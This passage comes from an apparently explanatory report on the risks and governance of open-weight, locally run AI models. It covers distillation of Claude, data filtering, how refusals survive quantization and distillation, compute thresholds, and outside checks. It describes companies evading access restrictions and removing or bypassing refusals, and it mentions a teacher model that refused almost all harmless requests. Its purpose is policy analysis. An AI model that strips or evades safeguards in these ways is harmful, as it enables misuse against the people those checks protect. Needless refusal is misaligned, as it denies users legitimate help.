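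Anthropic also warns that its safeguards don't carry over to a model distilled from Claude. That may be true of its classifiers, which run on Anthropic's servers, but open-weight models can have their own safeguards. The Chinese models in the BOSSAI case refused to help with hacking. However, anyone who has a model's weights can remove its refusals.

#### Does restricting access slow the spread?

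Anthropic's countermeasures include classifiers that look for copying, identity checks, and showing users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of all of it. Some evidence suggests that restrictions work. Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable's cyber skills but gave up because the model's safeguards made the results worse. Anthropic has seen no attempts to copy Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which aren't available to the general public.

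But Zhipu then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, Alibaba moved its requests to a second group. A restriction by one provider may therefore do little unless others apply similar ones.

Another obstacle is that even a small fraction of the traffic can contain a lot of training data. Software agents in Open-SWE-Traces took roughly 100 turns per task. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges were one such turn, they would make about 1.5 million trajectories. Blocking 99% of those would still leave about 15,000, four times as many as *SWE-Next* used to train its 7B student. Many of the exchanges surely weren't turns in coding tasks, so the actual number would be smaller.

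Small models also don't seem to need the best teacher, as the experiment by Liang, Huang and colleagues suggests. The two teachers in Open-SWE-Traces were open-weight models from MiniMax and Alibaba. If Anthropic is right about those companies, some of Claude's ability may already be in models that anyone can download and use as teachers, and new restrictions can't remove it.

Restricting access probably slows the spread of the newest skills, but nobody has measured by how much. The lag between models that run on home computers and frontier models can't show this, because copying was going on while the lag was measured. Zhipu's failure with Fable suggests a possible test. If strong safeguards on cyber skills hold back copying, open models should start to fall further behind in those skills than in others.

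## Which other checks apply to a model on private hardware?

A provider can't watch an agent that runs on its user's computer, but other checks can still limit the harm it does. Developers can choose what to train a model on and test it before release. After release, laws still apply, and websites and banks can refuse the agent's requests. Safeguards inside the model mostly prevent accidents and casual misuse, because a determined owner can remove them. Outside checks are harder to avoid, but they cover only what the agent does beyond its own machine.

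### Testing a model before release

Anyone can train an open-weight model further, so testing only the released version isn't enough. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained versions of it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). These versions did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. The trained versions may have been slightly better at biology than other open-weight models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

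Comparisons like this estimate marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do without it. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) recommend worst-case tests for all open-weight models near the frontier. They work for Concordia AI, a safety organization, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer also known as Zhipu. They argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, because its developer can't block users later. If the risk is moderate, they suggest releasing the model in stages. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in 2026, when it had security partners test the model first, then widened access, and released the weights last.

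These tests help only if the developer is willing to run them and act on the results. The results also go out of date, since a better harness or more training can make a model more capable. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over many releases, even if each one looks acceptable. They recommend only lighter measures, such as simplified evaluation, for models well below the frontier, which would include most models that fit on a home computer. Ordinary users may wait longer for a model because of the testing, or never get it if it fails.

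### Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous information by filtering its training data. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9B models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. For some of the models, they used software to remove documents containing terms linked to biological threats. In one version, a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% of the training compute. The filtered models had much less knowledge of biological threats, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

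The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the models' original training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that someone with suitable data and the skill to use it could reverse the safeguard for less than $100 in computing time.

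Maiwald and colleagues found much the same when they trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences, leaving out those from viruses. Filtering made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly affected their predictions for other proteins. Further training restored almost all of the lost ability, for about $80 in the case of the largest model. Filtering can therefore stop a casual user, but it won't stop a competent team that has the missing data.

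Removing individual tokens from the training data may work better than removing whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents, the model matched an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the compute. Refusal training on medical questions also worked better in the filtered models than in the unfiltered one, even though the filtered models understood less about medicine.

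Filtering has two weaknesses for agents. First, O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that appears in its context, and an agent with a search tool can put it there. Second, hacking draws on the same skills as programming and defending computers, and a coding agent that had never learned how software fails would be of little use. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats it as an open question whether filtering can separate such skills.

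Filtering also makes a model less useful to people with legitimate questions about the filtered subject. When Rathi and Radford asked their filtered models ordinary health questions, a language model judged the answers about ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. A filter for dangerous virology could likewise make a model less useful to students and vaccine researchers. Maiwald and colleagues describe a possible solution, in which developers confine the sensitive knowledge to a removable part of the model and could then give trusted users the full version. According to Tse and colleagues, researchers have so far shown this only on a small scale.

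### Do refusals survive compression?

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. The available measurements suggest that moderate quantization leaves most refusals in place. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports how many of 320 harmful requests several older models refused as the precision of their KV cache fell:

| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
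|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 72.8% | 72.2% | 73.1% | 71.6% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.3% | 64.4% | 65.0% | 76.6% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 51.9% | 50.6% | 49.7% | 32.8% | 16.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.6% | 33.8% | 33.4% | 32.2% | 18.4% |

A model's refusal rate can stay nearly the same while its responses to individual requests change, much as accuracy hid changes in individual answers in the experiments by Dutta and colleagues. At 4 bits, Mistral's refusal rate fell by only 2.2 points, but the model complied with 20.2% of the requests it had refused at 16 bits. It also refused some requests it had answered at 16 bits, which nearly offset the drop in refusals.

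These figures are for a quantized cache, but most local users quantize the weights, where the evidence is less consistent. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) cites earlier audits that disagree about whether quantization makes refusals more or less common, and a study in which failures at 2 bits were concentrated in the smallest models. *Silent Alarm* (2026) describes cases in which 4-bit weights preserved or improved a model's trustworthiness. Anyone who relies on a model's refusals should test the exact file they plan to use.

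Distillation seems to be a bigger threat. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that students became more likely to comply with harmful requests even when they learned only harmless tasks. This happened in several model families, though automated judges did the scoring. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), jailbreak attempts against the teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, succeeded only 3.1% of the time, but its students had notable safety failures.

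Student models trained on agent trajectories could be especially vulnerable. A filter that keeps only completed tasks removes every case in which the teacher rightly refused, so the student is trained on no examples of refusal.

Developers can deliberately transfer refusals through distillation, though. *SafeSteer* (2026) describes distillation from a teacher so cautious that it refused nearly all of 805 harmless requests. The students learned its safety behaviour without the excessive caution. This helps ordinary users, for whom needless refusals are the safeguard's main drawback. But an owner who doesn't want refusals can still avoid them, as the operator in the BOSSAI hacking case did by switching to altered models.

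### Which models do the compute thresholds cover?

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both identify the most powerful models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train them. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a much lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, for general-purpose models, whose developers have lighter duties. Open-source models below the systemic-risk level are exempt from some of those lighter duties, but their developers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

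California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Among other duties, developers with annual revenues over $500 million must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, according to BillTrack50.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on AI models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

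#### A student below its teacher's threshold

For a dense language model with P parameters, trained on D tokens, the guidelines give the approximation

training compute ≈ 6 × P × D.

For each token, the model uses about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to learn from the error. Suppose a developer trains a 27B student on 15 trillion tokens of ordinary text. A teacher with a trillion parameters then writes 100 billion tokens, and the student learns from the best 10 billion. The numbers are invented but realistic:

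| Step | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher on 20 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Training the student on ordinary text | 6 × 2.7 × 10^10 × 1.5 × 10^13 | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| Writing the teacher's examples | 2 × 10^12 × 10^11 | 2 × 10^23 |
| Training the student on the examples | 6 × 2.7 × 10^10 × 10^10 | 1.6 × 10^21 |

The teacher exceeds both thresholds. Under the EU guidelines, the student's developer must count the compute used to generate examples that aren't public, including the 90 billion tokens it discarded, but not the compute used to train the teacher. That brings the student's total to about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the EU threshold and less than 3% of California's. To reach the EU threshold through ordinary training alone, the student would have to train on about 62 trillion tokens.

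California's definition, as Orrick summarizes it, covers the original training run and later changes to the same model, so the training of a separate teacher model probably doesn't count there either.

The EU guidelines include the compute behind any existing weights that a developer builds into a new model. If the student had started as a pruned copy of the teacher, its total would apparently include the teacher's 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Two students of the same size and ability could therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

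#### Models that someone else has modified

Under the guidelines, a person who modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Reaching that limit with the 27B student would take roughly 5 trillion tokens of further training. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning will stay below it.

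Some changes that matter for safety also fall far below the one-third threshold. A third of the training in *Deep Ignorance* would be about 183 billion tokens, roughly 600 times the 300 million tokens of further training that the filtered models resisted. Quantizing a finished model usually involves little or no training, so a person who uploads a 4-bit copy doesn't become a provider under this test. California counts the compute used for later modifications toward the model's total, so a fine-tuned copy of a model above 10^26 operations stays above that level.

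The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, and it can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk on other grounds. In a finding in *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature likewise warned that models behind the frontier could pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and might then need further legislation.

The EU threshold could also change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review among the Commission's priorities for the year. But in April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. Raising it would exempt large models that no longer stand out, but would still not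 cover small models that have caught up with last year's large ones.

These laws put duties on the companies that develop and supply models. They place no direct burden on someone running a model at home, although a developer might respond by delaying a release or keeping it out of a market. They also can't be enforced on copies that people have already downloaded.

### Checks where the agent acts

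When an agent makes a payment, posts a message or uploads code, it has to use a system that someone else controls. The operator of that system can refuse the action without knowing which model is behind it. A bank can ask the account holder to confirm a large payment by phone, and a website can limit how many accounts a visitor opens. Code hosts can scan uploads for malware, and a company can block network connections that its staff don't need.

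These services can also collect evidence that a model's provider never sees. The company that ran more than 4,700 fake dating profiles needed accounts on the apps, no matter where its model ran. The ransomware attack on UK schools also left evidence in the timing of its commands.

In a typical proposal for agent identification, an agent presents a digital credential that shows who is responsible for it, and the service checks the signature. A shop could accept orders from identified agents, put tighter limits on anonymous ones and block a credential after abuse. A local agent could use such a credential as easily as a hosted one, but a dishonest owner could leave it out and have the agent use an ordinary browser to pass as a person. Identification would therefore probably do more to help honest owners get access than to keep dishonest ones out.

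Bank confirmations are a minor nuisance, but other checks could considerably reduce users' privacy. A credential that works everywhere could let websites link a person's activities. If sites responded to disguised agents by asking every visitor for identification, people who don't use agents would lose privacy too.

Tse and colleagues see sites that offer models for download as a natural place for identity checks and other access controls, since the developer no longer deals with each user. They also note that restrictions on a model's use often disappear when someone uploads a modified copy. Hugging Face alone hosts far too many models for anyone to check every copy by hand.

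In biology, companies that make DNA to order provide a physical checkpoint because they can screen each requested sequence, whether the customer designed it with a hosted model, a local model or no model. Tse and colleagues include mandatory screening among the measures that make a society more resilient. No such checkpoint exists when a local agent deletes its owner's files, so the only protections are confirmation prompts and backups.

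### Patching and incident reports

Faster patching reduces the damage any attacker can do, with or without AI. Because models that run on home computers lag behind frontier models, defenders may have several months to fix flaws before local agents can find them. The fixes work only if people install them, which interrupts users and requires owners of devices that no longer get updates to buy replacements.

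Open-weight models can also help defenders. A company can use one to inspect its own software without sending confidential code to a provider. Tse and colleagues write that the benefit depends on whether defences improve faster than attackers gain new abilities. They therefore want developers to consider, before releasing a model, how well society can cope with it. A model that is too risky to release one year might be acceptable the next.

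Incident reporting is weaker for local agents. Regulators can question large companies, and Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The developer of a small model below the thresholds usually has no comparable duty, so reports about local agents have to come mainly from victims, banks and security companies. These reports would be more useful if they explained how investigators knew that the model ran locally.

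### The case for open local models

Supporters of open local models point to benefits that hosted models can't fully provide. A clinic can keep patient records in the building, and a user without a reliable internet connection can still work. Nobody can withdraw the model or raise its price. Communities can adapt models to languages that large companies neglect.

Outside research depends on open weights too. Researchers can't independently compare a hosted model at 16-bit and 4-bit precision or examine its internal activity, so they could hardly have done the experiments on quantized agents without downloadable models. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models so others could study them. They see filtering as a way to make open releases safer, not a reason to stop them.

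Supporters will probably accept different checks depending on which benefit they value most. Someone who wants privacy loses very little from pre-release tests but a lot from identity checks for downloads or agents. A virologist may care more about filtering. Staged release reduces independence, because the developer decides who gets the model first. Tse and colleagues accept that loss for models with moderate risk, and argue that the question is often how to release a model, rather than whether to.

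Some supporters also point to marginal risk, arguing that withholding one small model achieves little if people can already download similar ones. This is a good argument for most models that run at home, because larger open models with similar abilities came out before them. It is much weaker for the first open model to gain a dangerous new ability, because nobody can recall that model once it is released.
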